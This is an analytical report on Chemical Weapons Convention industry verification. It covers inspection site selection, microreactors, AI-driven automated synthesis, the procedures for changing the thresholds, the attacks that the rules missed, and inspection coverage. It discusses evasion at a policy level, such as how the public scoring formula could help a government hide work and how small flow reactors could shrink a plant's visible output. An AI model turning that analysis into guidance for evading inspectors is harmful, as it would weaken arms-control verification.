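In 2019 the Secretariat changed the method to make quick repeat visits less likely. The average gap between visits to the same site then rose, and the plan for 2020 included OCPF inspections in 46 countries. The OPCW warned at the time that this improvement would probably not last. The plan for 2021 included 40 countries, and the plan for 2022 included 41. Including inspections of scheduled chemicals, the 2022 plan covered 42 of the 79 countries with inspectable facilities, or 53 per cent.

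The OPCW is also running short of new sites to visit in most countries. By 2022 three quarters of the 79 countries had few or no unvisited OCPFs left, while four countries had between 50 and 350 in each of the three pools. The OPCW expected that within a few years only four or five countries would have many left.

The cap makes this a serious problem because five countries can together receive no more than 100 Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections a year. The OPCW carried out 147 such inspections in 2024. If it carried out the same number when only five countries still had unvisited sites, at least 47 would have to be repeat visits in other countries, while many sites in the five countries waited for their first.

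The evaluation for 2022 appears to be the latest the OPCW has published. As far as published documents show, governments had not agreed by late 2026 on a permanent method or on how to use their own proposals.

### Targeting, deterrence and fairness between countries

The scoring formula is public, and every government knows what it has declared. If the Secretariat always started with the highest scores, which mark the plants a government could most easily convert, a government that wanted to hide weapons work could calculate its sites' scores and choose one that inspectors would never reach. The OPCW therefore described its split between the pools as a balance between targeting and deterrence. In 2009 the United States also wanted inspections to continue at sites of high, medium and low relevance.

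Inspections are a weak deterrent at low-scoring sites, since pool C received only about seven visits worldwide in 2015. A few visits there are still worthwhile because they test whether the scores are accurate. A site that seems harmless from its declaration may have flexible equipment that the declaration does not mention, and the Secretariat can discover such errors only by visiting some sites it expects to be irrelevant.

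Fairness is harder to define. When every country had the same odds of selection, inspectors kept returning to countries with small industries and hardly visited most of the world's plants. Giving every site the same odds would send most inspections to a handful of countries, and the cap would block many of them. The square-root rule is a reasonable compromise. In the 2022 plan, Asia had 59 per cent of the inspectable sites and 51 per cent of the inspections, while Eastern Europe had 4 per cent of the sites and 8 per cent of the inspections.

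The Secretariat could target inspections better by ranking all sites worldwide instead of country by country, or by giving the score more weight within each pool. Either change would probably reduce the share of countries that receive inspections, which is already close to the 50 per cent minimum. It would also send more inspections to countries near their caps, which the Secretariat cannot raise because they are part of the treaty.

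More detailed declarations would avoid much of this conflict. If governments reported whether a plant works in batches and can switch products, the Secretariat could choose more relevant sites in each country without changing its number of inspections. But the 2011 recommendation included a promise that governments would not have to provide additional information.

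## Microreactors and the pressure to revise the tonnages, 2005 to 2026

When negotiators set the thresholds, flexible chemical plants mostly worked in batches, and an inspector could roughly estimate a plant's output from the size of its vessels. Since the 1990s, engineers have developed much smaller, continuous reactors. Export control officials and the OPCW's scientific advisers have discussed whether this equipment weakens the treaty's rules. Other changes in industry, especially in pharmaceuticals, have raised the wider question of whether the 1993 tonnages are still right.

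### How a flow reactor works

Workers have to fill and empty a batch vessel for each reaction. In a flow reactor, pumps continuously push the ingredients through a tube or channel, where they react, and the product comes out at the other end.

A microreactor is a flow reactor with channels between 0.01 and 1 millimetre across. *Microreactor Technology in Warfare Agent Chemistry* (Zaugg, Ducry and Curty, 2013) describes two forms, a flat chip with channels inside it and a coil of chemically resistant tubing. All three worked on the subject at Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. A narrow channel has a large wall area relative to the liquid inside, so heat escapes quickly and the ingredients mix well, which often gives a purer product. Dangerous reactions are also safer because only a little material reacts at any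 moment.

A single microreactor makes little product per minute. Operators can increase the total by running it for longer, widening its channels or running several units side by side. Parallel units keep the channels narrow, but each needs an even supply of ingredients, and a blockage in one can disturb the others. According to Zaugg and colleagues, industry prefers to enlarge its reactors. The Scientific Advisory Board of the OPCW noted in 2018 that the continuous-flow systems used for industrial-scale production are typically large and designed for one product.

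### Weight and visible size

The worry about microreactors combines two claims, that small equipment escapes the thresholds and that it escapes notice.

The first claim is mostly wrong. The treaty's industry rules are based on the weight of a chemical, not the size of the equipment, except for the vessel limits at the single small-scale facility for Schedule 1 chemicals. A plant that runs nonstop for a year needs to make only about 57 grams a minute, just under four tablespoons of a watery liquid, to reach 30 tonnes. If it makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 or PSF chemical in a year, its government must declare the site, even if the reactor fits on a table.

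| Yearly threshold | Where it applies | Average output of a plant that never stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | Schedule 2 precursors, declaration | 1.9 grams a minute |
| 10 tonnes | Schedule 2 precursors, inspection | 19 grams a minute |
| 30 tonnes | Schedule 3 and PSF chemicals, declaration | 57 grams a minute |
| 200 tonnes | Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, inspection | 380 grams a minute |

Parallel units do not change this. Twelve units in one building, each making 5 grams a minute, would together make about 31.5 tonnes a year. They would normally count as one plant, because the treaty's definition allows a plant to contain several production units.

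The second claim is stronger. Suppose a company makes 30 tonnes a year of a sulphur compound for dyes. If it makes one batch a day, each batch must yield about 82 kilograms. If it uses a flow reactor that material passes through in ten minutes, the reactor holds less than 600 grams of product at a time. Solvents would add to both figures, but the batch vessel would still need to be far larger. A visitor can therefore infer much less about a plant's output from its equipment if it uses a flow reactor.

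Experts at a workshop in Zagreb in October 2017 said that inspections often focused on classical batch manufacture, while a continuous plant could reach the same capacity with a much smaller reactor, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board's Workshop on Trends in Chemical Production* (2017). Most participants thought that small, flexible, modular equipment created more opportunities for clandestine work. They also asked how the Convention would deal with mobile production units.

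But the workshop noted that a continuous plant still has to stock its ingredients and products. The dye company would ship about 2.5 tonnes of product a month, and its raw materials would weigh at least as much. It would also have waste to treat and deliveries to record. Inspectors already depend on such records to check past output, and small reactors make them more dependent. These reactors matter most at undeclared sites, where there are no records to check.

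### What specialists concluded about the risk

Much of the early debate was about how many reactions would work in a microreactor. In 2005 chemists at the Swiss company Lonza published a review of 86 industrial processes and judged 63 per cent of them unsuitable. Spiez Laboratory later carried out a similar review of 81 procedures used in its own defensive research, and presented the work to the Australia Group, the export control forum, in June 2012.

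Zaugg and colleagues rejected 66 per cent of the procedures because they formed solids, which block the channels, and another 9 per cent because the reactions were so slow that the material would have to stay in the reactor too long. The remaining 25 per cent passed. The group concluded that microreactors had no benefits for classic warfare chemistry. It added that almost every batch procedure would need its own set-up, which would take considerable time and effort to develop.

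That conclusion is stronger than the figures support, since a quarter of the procedures passed. The survey also assessed the procedures as they stood in 2012, and the group acknowledged that new developments might make more reactions possible. It is still the most concrete published evidence on the question, and it shows that a microreactor is not a general replacement for a batch vessel.

Philipp Bleek and Cyrus Jabbari of the Middlebury Institute studied the question for the US National Defense University. They saw significant potential for microreactors both to enable chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and to counter them. But in the summary published by CTEC, a research centre at the institute, they thought that only states that already had sophisticated capabilities were likely to use microreactors for weapons. Such states could probably make chemical weapons in other ways, so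 microreactors would mainly help them do so less visibly.

The OPCW's advisers became more concerned over time. In 2018 the Board wrote that the use of microreactors to shrink a weapons-making system "remains of concern". It also pointed out that flow systems can leak or clog, problems that anyone misusing them would have to solve, and that ordinary laboratory glassware is also small. On this view, microreactors added little to the risk from small amounts, and making larger amounts would require considerable skill.

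By 2023 the Board thought that advances in other fields were rapidly solving the technical problems, including the handling of solids. It warned in its OPCW report that because flow reactors are safer and often give higher yields, they could help non-state actors carry out hazardous reactions and produce toxic materials on a large scale. It also thought mobile flow systems could aid disarmament by destroying chemical weapons where inspectors found them.

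Cheaper equipment was one reason for the change. According to the Board, only experts could make flow reactors to the necessary standard before 2016. By 2023, people could 3D-print small ones easily and affordably, including in chemically resistant plastics. This reduces two older obstacles, cost and corrosion. But the pumps, seals and storage tanks must also withstand corrosive chemicals, and somebody still has to keep the process stable for days or weeks.

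The Board's 2023 warning describes a possibility without estimating its likelihood. The Board wrote in the same report that applying flow technology to commercially relevant products "remains a challenge". If established companies with trained engineers found it difficult, a small group working in secret would probably find it harder. Bleek and Jabbari's view therefore seems closer to the evidence, although cheaper equipment and better software have weakened their case.

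### Slow uptake in industry

Companies have adopted flow chemistry more slowly than its advocates expected. The Board noted in 2018 that a new medicine typically takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, and drug companies avoid technology that would lengthen the process. A company that changes how it makes an existing medicine must prove to regulators again that the method works. The Board therefore expected new methods to arrive mostly with new products.

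Five years later it found that continuous manufacturing was "gaining momentum" in the pharmaceutical and chemical industries. The International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates rules for medicines, had adopted a guideline on continuous manufacturing, Q13, in November 2022. Clear rules should make companies less reluctant to switch, but the guideline is not evidence of how many have.

By 2026 flow reactors were an established research tool and were used in some drug and fine-chemical production. The OPCW has no easy way to count them, because governments do not have to report whether an OCPF works in batches or continuously.

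Participants in the Zagreb workshop observed that automation gives companies tighter control of their processes and can make a plant's activities more transparent. Modern plants are therefore not necessarily harder to inspect. Automation can also make plants less flexible and therefore harder to convert. These advantages apply to regulated companies, which keep records and let inspectors in.

### Automated laboratories and artificial intelligence

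The Board's recent work has focused more on who can run the equipment than on its size. It heard a briefing on laboratory automation at its 2024 session, according to OPCW (2024), and recommended a temporary working group on artificial intelligence (AI). The group began a one-year mandate on 1 January 2025. Its questions included how well AI can plan the production of a chemical and what automated or remote production might mean for the treaty.

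The Board had already described a robotic system that combined planning software with a flow reactor and made 15 molecules of medical interest. In April 2025 the working group's chair, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, told the Board that a large language model can propose a way to make a specific chemical and that robotic equipment can then make it, without a human having to intervene at any stage (OPCW, *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session*, 2025).

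The equipment is also becoming cheaper. At the same session, Nadya Peek of the University of Washington presented Jubilee, an open-source machine that scientists can build partly from 3D-printed parts and adapt for laboratory work. In the discussion, someone raised the concern that malicious users might repurpose such tools.

The working group held its third meeting in September 2025 (OPCW, *Summary of the Third Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working*, 2025) and finished the following year with its final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026). The report has 120 pages and 16 recommendations, according to an OPCW presentation (2026). One of the group's four subgroups covered prediction, synthesis and production.

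Laboratory robots usually work with amounts far below any tonnage in the treaty, and an automated plant that made 30 tonnes would have to be declared like any other. Automation could still make misuse easier by reducing the need for skilled staff. Skill has been one of the main limits on misuse, and a secret project that needs fewer people also has fewer who might report it. Lowering the tonnages would do little about either problem.

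### Medicines made in kilograms

The Board challenged the tonnages most directly when it discussed the drug industry. Some modern medicines are so potent that a few kilograms supply a large market. Companies make the ingredients for these medicines in sealed equipment that protects workers from even tiny doses. In 2018 the Board wrote that these plants can resemble Schedule 1 facilities but may produce too little to count as OCPFs.

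One example is cancer drugs that use an antibody to carry a cell poison to a tumour. The Board reported that the reactors for these drugs hold between 6 and 600 litres and that a batch weighs up to 3 kilograms. A plant that made one 3-kilogram batch a week would produce 156 kilograms a year. The general OCPF threshold of 200 tonnes is almost 1,300 times that amount. The Board expected that more personalised treatment might lead to smaller batches of a wider range of medicines.

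Plants that make highly toxic drug ingredients are a clearer problem for the thresholds than microreactors are. A flow plant that makes 31 tonnes of a PSF chemical is declarable whatever its size. A plant that makes 156 kilograms of a highly toxic drug ingredient is not, although its output is a very poor guide to its capability.

In 2018, the Board offered to examine the inspection thresholds for facilities that make highly toxic chemicals in small amounts. It also wanted a review of the Schedules, including whether inspectors could accurately monitor Schedule 3 chemicals at plants making more than 100,000 tonnes a year. For plants that use biological processes, it suggested assessing whether to exempt some types or revise the OCPF thresholds.

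A survey that the OPCW presented at the Zagreb workshop gives the background to the third suggestion. Only about 40 per cent of the 32 governments that replied said they declared every plant making discrete organic chemicals, whatever the process. If all governments did so, makers of alcohol for drinks and fuel would be affected most. The Board therefore suggested both more coverage of small, highly relevant plants and less coverage of large, harmless ones, but did not propose a new figure for either.

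### How governments can change the numbers

Article XV of the Convention provides two ways to change the text. A full amendment needs a special conference, which is held only if at least a third of States Parties (65 of 193) support considering the proposal. A majority of all States Parties must then vote in favour, with none against, and every state that voted in favour must ratify the change, so a single government can block it.

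The treaty also has a simplified procedure for changing its annexes. A State Party sends its proposal to the Director-General, who has 60 days to assess the consequences. The Executive Council has 90 days to recommend for or against. If it recommends approval and no State Party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. An uncontested proposal could take effect in about a year.

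If anyone objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties. The Conference tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, so a single objector can delay the proposal but not veto it.

The simplified procedure covers changes to the Verification Annex, which contains the tonnages, only if they are "of an administrative or technical nature". The treaty does not specify whether a change to a threshold qualifies. A government that wanted a new figure could call the change technical, since the figure depends on how industry works. An opponent could answer that the old figures were a political bargain about how much of a burden industry should bear. The Conference would have to settle that question as well.

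Governments can tighten control of an individual chemical more easily by moving it to another Schedule than by changing the general thresholds. Any change to the Schedules can use the simplified procedure without having to qualify as technical. Moving a precursor from Schedule 3 to Part B of Schedule 2 would lower its declaration threshold from 30 tonnes to 1 tonne and extend the rules to plants that process or consume it.

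Governments have used the simplified procedure only a few times. They relaxed the notice period for small shipments of saxitoxin in 1999, and in 2005 they gave states that joined late, such as Libya, more time to convert former weapons plants. In November 2019 the Conference approved the four new entries in Schedule 1, which took effect on 7 June 2020. As far as published records show, no declaration or inspection tonnage has changed since 1993. Governments have instead adjusted coverage through Conference decisions, such as those on dilute mixtures and captive use.

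The subject was under discussion again by 2025. That April, the Board recommended considering seven workshops before the next review conference. One would provide a scientific basis for "ongoing discussions" about changes to the Schedules and related matters, with "declaration thresholds" mentioned only as an example. The Board's secretary said its next full report on science and technology should be ready by early autumn 2027.

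### Arguments for and against new thresholds

The main argument for revising the thresholds is that they are old. Negotiators set them when a plant's importance depended more on its tonnage. Potent medicines have since weakened that connection, and small continuous reactors have made output harder to judge by eye. A threshold that covers a fuel-alcohol plant but misses a maker of highly toxic drug ingredients directs attention to the wrong plant.

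The strongest objection to lowering the OCPF threshold is practical. If a lower threshold raised the number of declared sites in a country from 100 to 160, the yearly cap on inspections would rise only from 8 to 11, so the average site would be less likely to be inspected. To cover the plant that makes 156 kilograms of a drug ingredient, governments would have to cut the general threshold by more than 99.9 per cent, which would add a great many small manufacturers with no relevance to weapons.

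Exempting low-risk plants would also have the less obvious drawback of lowering the limit on inspections. A country with 200 declared sites can receive 13 inspections a year, but if half of the sites became exempt, the limit would fall to 8, though the remaining inspections would be better targeted.

Leaving the thresholds unchanged also has value. Companies and national laws have used them for decades, and the dispute over PFIB showed how long governments can take to agree on one new figure. A proposal to change one tonnage might reopen the compromise behind the rest. More detailed declarations would help the Technical Secretariat find relevant plants without changing the thresholds.

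On balance, microreactors are a poor reason to lower the tonnages but a better reason to set a separate, much lower threshold for a short list of highly toxic chemicals. Such a list would resemble the unnumbered list in the rolling text of the late 1980s and would probably revive the dispute over whether toxicity alone justifies listing a chemical. Drug companies would probably resist disclosing which potent ingredients they make and where.

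## Weapons programmes and attacks compared with the thresholds, 1995 to 2026

Police, hospital laboratories, OPCW investigators and eventually a new Syrian government uncovered the best-known chemical attacks and secret stocks since 1995. As far as published findings show, no industrial declaration or routine inspection revealed any of them. Some attackers used amounts far below every threshold, some used chemicals on no list, and some governments hid sites or made false declarations. Several cases involved two of these problems.

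### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Forman and Kelle (2022), in *Chemical Weapons in the Asia-Pacific*, count nineteen deaths and more than a thousand temporary hospital admissions. The cult used a few kilograms of sarin in Tokyo, according to published accounts. Governments had already signed the Convention, but it did not enter into force until 1997.

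The cult would probably have escaped detection under the industry rules even if they had applied. Sarin is on Schedule 1, and a few kilograms is well above the 100 grams at which a government must declare a research facility. But a government can declare only what it knows about, and the cult was very unlikely to have sought approval.

The rules on precursors would not have helped much either. Making a few kilograms of sarin takes kilograms of precursors, while the declaration threshold for a Schedule 2 precursor is 1 tonne. The cult had its own production facilities and may have bought far more than it used. If it had consumed more than a tonne of a Schedule 2 precursor in a year, it would have had to declare its site, but the government would have depended on the cult to do so. Buyers of Schedule 3 chemicals do not have to declare them.

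The police came much closer. They suspected the cult after the Matsumoto attack, and its members knew of the investigation and stopped production in early 1995. The cult staged the Tokyo attack hastily when a raid seemed imminent. Against a group like this, the most useful part of the treaty is probably Article VII, which requires every State Party to adopt national laws that enforce the ban.

In a later example, the OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that units of the Islamic State group fired sulphur mustard, another Schedule 1 chemical, at the Syrian town of Marea on 1 September 2015. The group held territory where no government could have collected declarations or escorted inspectors.

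### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) puts the death toll at about 1,400. Bashar al-Assad's government then declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and their ingredients.

Until then, the industry rules had affected Syria only through the restrictions on selling scheduled chemicals to countries outside the treaty. After joining, Syria had to declare its chemical weapons whatever the quantity, so the industrial thresholds cannot explain what it omitted from its declaration.

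Inspectors confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, and other countries destroyed the chemicals removed from Syria in 2014, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). But the declaration was incomplete, and by the end of 2024 Syria had amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites, work on six more chemical warfare agents and a substantial amount of munitions.

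The Technical Secretariat had raised 26 problems with Syria's declaration since 2014, and 19 were still open in March 2026. They involved "large quantities" of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors had not verified, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The OPCW has not published a total weight for them.

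Inspectors had much better access to two Syrian sites than the industry rules would have given them. From 2016 the OPCW had a mandate to inspect the Barzah and Jamrayah facilities of Syria's military research centre twice a year, with access to every room. In November 2018 inspectors found a Schedule 2 chemical at Barzah. Six years later, Syria had still not given the OPCW enough information to resolve the issue.

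Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. The OPCW now has information on more than 100 locations that may have been involved in the programme, besides the 26 that Syria had declared. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 of them and concluded that at least four might have to be declared. Laboratories found two chemical warfare agents and a breakdown product in samples from barrels buried at one site.

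The largest discovery came that month, when inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The bombs were the same type as those used in 2017 attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets matched those used in Ghouta, according to the Syrian state news agency report *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026). The new government has an interest in exposing its predecessor, but the OPCW's monthly report confirms the discovery.

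Syria then declared another production facility, two stores, empty munitions and a newly found chemical used to make nerve agents. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, which the Indian news site ThePrint places in the treaty's category for unfilled munitions and related equipment. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that in early November inspectors identified equipment they believe Syria had used to produce or deploy chemical weapons. Later that month Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW supervision, according to *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

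Russia does not accept this account. Its delegate told the UN Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and questioned how quickly it was assigning blame, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). France's delegate thought the discovery was only beginning to reveal the extent of the hidden programme.

The full extent of Syria's chemical weapons programme may never be known. In January 2026 inspectors visited a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that they had been removed a month earlier, reportedly to a scrapyard. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told *Arms Control Today* that he did not expect the country's declaration ever to be completely accurate.

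### Chlorine in Syria and tear gas in Ukraine

Assad's forces also used chlorine, which is not on any Schedule. In January 2026 OPCW investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people and affecting dozens more. Russia disputes the finding. Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026) records the Russian delegate's objection that investigators had not properly documented who had handled the cylinder before experts examined it.

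The ban depends on a chemical's purpose, so it covers such a cylinder. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council told Syria to declare any chlorine it did not hold for permitted purposes, along with its sarin and sarin precursors. Syria did not comply within the 90-day deadline.

Adding chlorine to Schedule 3 would have made little difference. Governments would have had to declare many large chlorine plants, but not a military unit that bought or seized a few cylinders. Their reports also would not have shown where individual cylinders went.

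OPCW laboratories have several times found CS, a tear gas used for riot control, in samples from the battlefield in Ukraine. The Convention allows police to use CS but bans it as a method of warfare. Governments must tell the OPCW which riot control agents they hold, but not how much of each. By the end of 2024, 137 had declared some. A declaration that a country holds CS therefore does not show whether its army plans to use it.

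### Novichok and the new entries in Schedule 1

Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. In March 2018 one of them poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but a woman in nearby Amesbury died that July after handling a discarded bottle of the agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denies involvement. The OPCW said in May 2018 that it could not determine how much agent the attackers had used in Salisbury, but that the amount was probably in the milligram range.

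The agent was not on any Schedule at the time. It contained phosphorus and fluorine, so it came under the rules for PSF chemicals, which have a declaration threshold of 30 tonnes a year at one plant. Governments responded to the attack by adding four entries to Schedule 1 in November 2019. Three cover Novichok-type agents and the fourth covers carbamates, a different group of nerve agents.

The change lowered the declaration threshold for a research facility making these agents by a factor of 300,000, from 30 tonnes to 100 grams. That is still far more than an assassin needs. Listing the agents is useful mainly because it restricts transfers between countries and because inspectors at industrial sites look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

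In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Russia. In October, the OPCW reported that his blood and urine contained traces of a nerve agent that was similar in structure to the newly listed ones but was not on the Schedules. The new entries had therefore left out a close relative of the agents they were meant to cover, even though two of the entries describe families of chemicals. Russia denied poisoning him.

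An assassination with a listed agent would have been just as hard to detect through the industry rules. In February 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died on the way to hospital. VX has always been on Schedule 1, but North Korea, which denies involvement, is outside the Convention and sends no declarations.

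### Epibatidine

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. On 14 February 2026 the foreign ministers of France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that their national investigations, based on samples from his remains, had found that he was poisoned with epibatidine.

Epibatidine is a toxin first found in a South American frog. Laboratories have made it since the 1990s in the search for new painkillers, but researchers gave up on it as a medicine because the safe dose was too close to the lethal one. According to the OPCW, it is more toxic than VX. Epibatidine is not on any Schedule, although two other natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, are on Schedule 1.

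Russia rejects the accusation, and its officials had attributed Navalny's death to natural causes. It sent diplomatic notes dated 16 February, 24 February and 5 March, which the OPCW circulated to all States Parties along with the five governments' statement. The Director-General at the time, Fernando Arias, told the five governments that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory, but he left the dispute to the States Parties.

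The industry rules are almost irrelevant to this case. Epibatidine contains no phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, so the only production threshold that could apply is the 200 tonnes for unscheduled organic chemicals. Adding it to Schedule 1 would make sense, since it is extremely toxic and has little commercial use. But the exemption for small research amounts would still apply, and someone making it to commit murder would not declare it.

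### Why the industry rules missed these cases

The table covers the main cases in which governments or investigators have identified a chemical. The last column gives the main reasons industrial declarations and routine inspections were unlikely to reveal these cases.

| Case | Chemical | On a Schedule at the time? | Published quantity | Why the rules missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1994–1995 | Sarin | Yes, but the treaty was not in force | A few kilograms in Tokyo | Small amount, hidden site |
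| Syria, stock declared in 2013 | Mustard gas, nerve agent precursors and others | Most of it | About 1,300 tonnes | Country outside the treaty until 2013 |
| Syria, weapons left out of the declaration | Several agents and precursors | Some of them | No total weight; dozens of munitions found in May 2026 | False declaration, hidden sites |
| Kafr Zeita, 2016 | Chlorine | No | At least one cylinder | Unlisted chemical, small amount |
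| Kim Jong-nam, 2017 | VX | Yes | No official figure | Small amount, suspected state outside the treaty |
| Salisbury, 2018 | Novichok | No | Probably milligrams | Unlisted chemical, small amount |
| Navalny, 2020 | Novichok-type agent | No | No official figure | Unlisted chemical, small amount |
| Navalny, 2024, according to five governments | Epibatidine | No | No official figure | Unlisted chemical, small amount |

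Lower thresholds cannot prevent attacks that use small amounts of a toxic chemical, because no inspectorate could monitor every laboratory able to make a few milligrams. Hospitals, forensic laboratories and police are better placed to deal with such attacks.

Governments can add chemicals to the Schedules, as they did in 2019. This makes the legal position clearer, but the lists will always be incomplete. The Convention's ban on chemicals intended for weapons also covers unlisted chemicals, but it is usually applied to them only after someone has used them.

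Hidden sites and false declarations are the most serious problem, since they can conceal large stocks. Lower thresholds do not help with this either, because a government willing to lie about a bomb store can also lie about a factory. Inspectors need access to undeclared sites. The treaty provides for challenge inspections for this purpose, but in Syria the OPCW relied on special mandates and then on a change of government.

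### Were the thresholds ever meant to catch these cases?

Defenders of the thresholds can reply that negotiators designed them to detect militarily significant programmes in civilian industry, not assassinations or terrorist attacks. This defence works well for the poisonings and fairly well for Aum Shinrikyo. Forman and Kelle point out that the cult killed nineteen people despite its considerable resources, which suggests that chemical weapons are not an easy way to cause mass casualties.

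The thresholds also look low enough to constrain a large national programme. The inspection threshold for a Schedule 2 precursor is 10 tonnes a year, less than 1 per cent of the weight of Syria's declared stock. Older arsenals were much larger. Forman and Kelle put the American one at more than 28,000 tonnes and the Soviet one at 40,000. A State Party that used its civilian plants to build even a Syrian-sized arsenal over a few years would probably have to exceed the thresholds or spread the work over many sites.

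But Syria also shows how narrow this defence is. Its weapons programme had its own facilities, and the most important omissions concerned weapons sites, not civilian factories. A government planning such a programme has good reason to keep it out of plants that inspectors might visit. The industry rules may have made cheating harder by closing off civilian plants, and Iraq's use of pesticide plants in the 1980s suggests they could. They may also have had no effect on Syria, and the published evidence is not enough to tell which is true.

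Military significance is also a poor guide to how governments have used chemical weapons, because a government that wants to terrorise a town needs far less than one preparing to fight another army. Koblentz (2026) writes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that Assad kept using them as part of his effort to stay in power, even after inspectors had verified the destruction of his declared stockpile. At Kafr Zeita, a single cylinder may have been enough to injure 35 people.

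None of these cases directly tests the thresholds' main purpose, because none involves a State Party diverting chemicals from a declared civilian plant. Inspectors have not found such a case in routine inspections either. In 2024 they recorded no "uncertainties" about compliance, although 11 of their 200 industry inspections raised issues that needed further attention. One would expect this record if companies were complying, but inspectors could also miss a small or well-hidden diversion.

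## How much of the industry is declared and inspected, 1997 to 2026

Coverage depends on three proportions: the share of relevant plants that governments declare, the share of declared sites that are open to routine inspection, and the share of those sites that inspectors visit in a year. The OPCW publishes the figures needed to calculate the last two. The first is unknown because nobody has counted the undeclared plants.

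### The declared sites

Governments had declared 5,502 sites by the end of 2024, and 5,072 of them were open to routine inspection, according to the OPCW.

| Category | Declared | Open to routine inspection | Share open to inspection | Countries with inspectable sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 100% | 24 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 50% | 24 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 94% | 31 |
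| OCPFs | 4,617 | 4,441 | 96% | 80 |
| All | 5,502 | 5,072 | 92% | 80 |

The inspection thresholds therefore exempt only 430 declared sites, and more than half of these are Schedule 2 sites. Thirteen of the 37 countries with Schedule 2 sites have none large enough for a routine Schedule 2 inspection. The 176 exempt OCPFs are presumably small PSF producers.

OCPFs make up 88 per cent of inspectable sites, so any figure for the whole industry mostly reflects them. The totals also slightly overstate the number of separate plant sites because they add up the four categories, and a site with both a Schedule 3 plant and other organic chemical plants apparently counts twice.

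The other 113 States Parties had declared no industrial sites. Among the 80 that had declared sites, a few countries have a large share of the total. At the end of 2006, five countries had about two thirds of the inspectable OCPFs. The OPCW's report for 2024 gives totals by category, not by country, but a minimum for India can be inferred from the yearly cap on inspections. India apparently received 19 Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections in 2019, which the cap allows only if a country has declared roughly 320 such sites or more.

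Fewer countries declare work with scheduled chemicals. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists the governments that forecast declarable work at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites in 2026. Twenty-one of them expected both kinds, including China, Germany, India, Japan, Russia and the United States.

The number of declared OCPFs has hardly changed in 15 years. It was more than 4,700 in 2009 and 4,617 at the end of 2024. Closures in countries such as Britain may have offset new plants elsewhere, or governments may have failed to find some of the new plants.

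### Inspections from 1997 to 2025

At first, inspectors focused mainly on scheduled chemicals and former weapons plants. They began visiting OCPFs in 2000, and by the end of 2007 they had visited 521 of about 4,560 inspectable OCPFs, or 11 per cent. The next table gives the number of Article VI inspections in all four categories since 2015.

| Year | Article VI inspections |
|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | 241 each year |
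| 2020 | 82 |
| 2021 | 80 |
| 2022 | 160 |
| 2023 | 196 |
| 2024 | 200 |
| 2025 | 200 |
| 2026 | 210 planned |
| 2027 | 241 planned |

The pandemic caused the collapse in inspections in 2020 and 2021, but the totals stayed near 200 afterwards because governments had planned for fewer inspections. The Secretariat completed 98 per cent of the 2023 plan, including every planned Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 inspection, according to the OPCW, and met its full targets in 2024 and 2025. If the old rate of 241 inspections a year had continued from 2020 to 2025, inspectors would have made 528 more visits, over two years' work at that rate.

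From 2015 to 2025 the Secretariat carried out 2,123 industry inspections. If each had been at a different site, they would have covered about 42 per cent of today's inspectable sites. The true share is lower because inspectors return to Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites every few years and also revisit some OCPFs.

According to the OPCW, the 200 inspections in 2025 covered 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 sites, 10 Schedule 3 sites and 130 OCPFs in 39 countries. If 80 countries still had inspectable industry that year, the inspections reached 49 per cent of them, just short of the Executive Council's 50 per cent minimum.

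Staff time limits how far inspection totals could rise. In 2024, a Schedule 2 inspection took 18 inspector-days on average and an OCPF inspection about 8, counting each inspector's days separately. At that rate, inspecting every inspectable OCPF once would take about 37,000 inspector-days. The OPCW used 2,223 inspector-days for all industry inspections that year, so inspecting them all once would take almost 17 years even if inspectors did no other industry work.

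The Secretariat saves on travel by combining inspections in one trip. It ran 54 combined missions in 2024, 42 within a single country and 12 across borders. This lowers the cost of each visit, but a team still has to spend time at every site and write a report.
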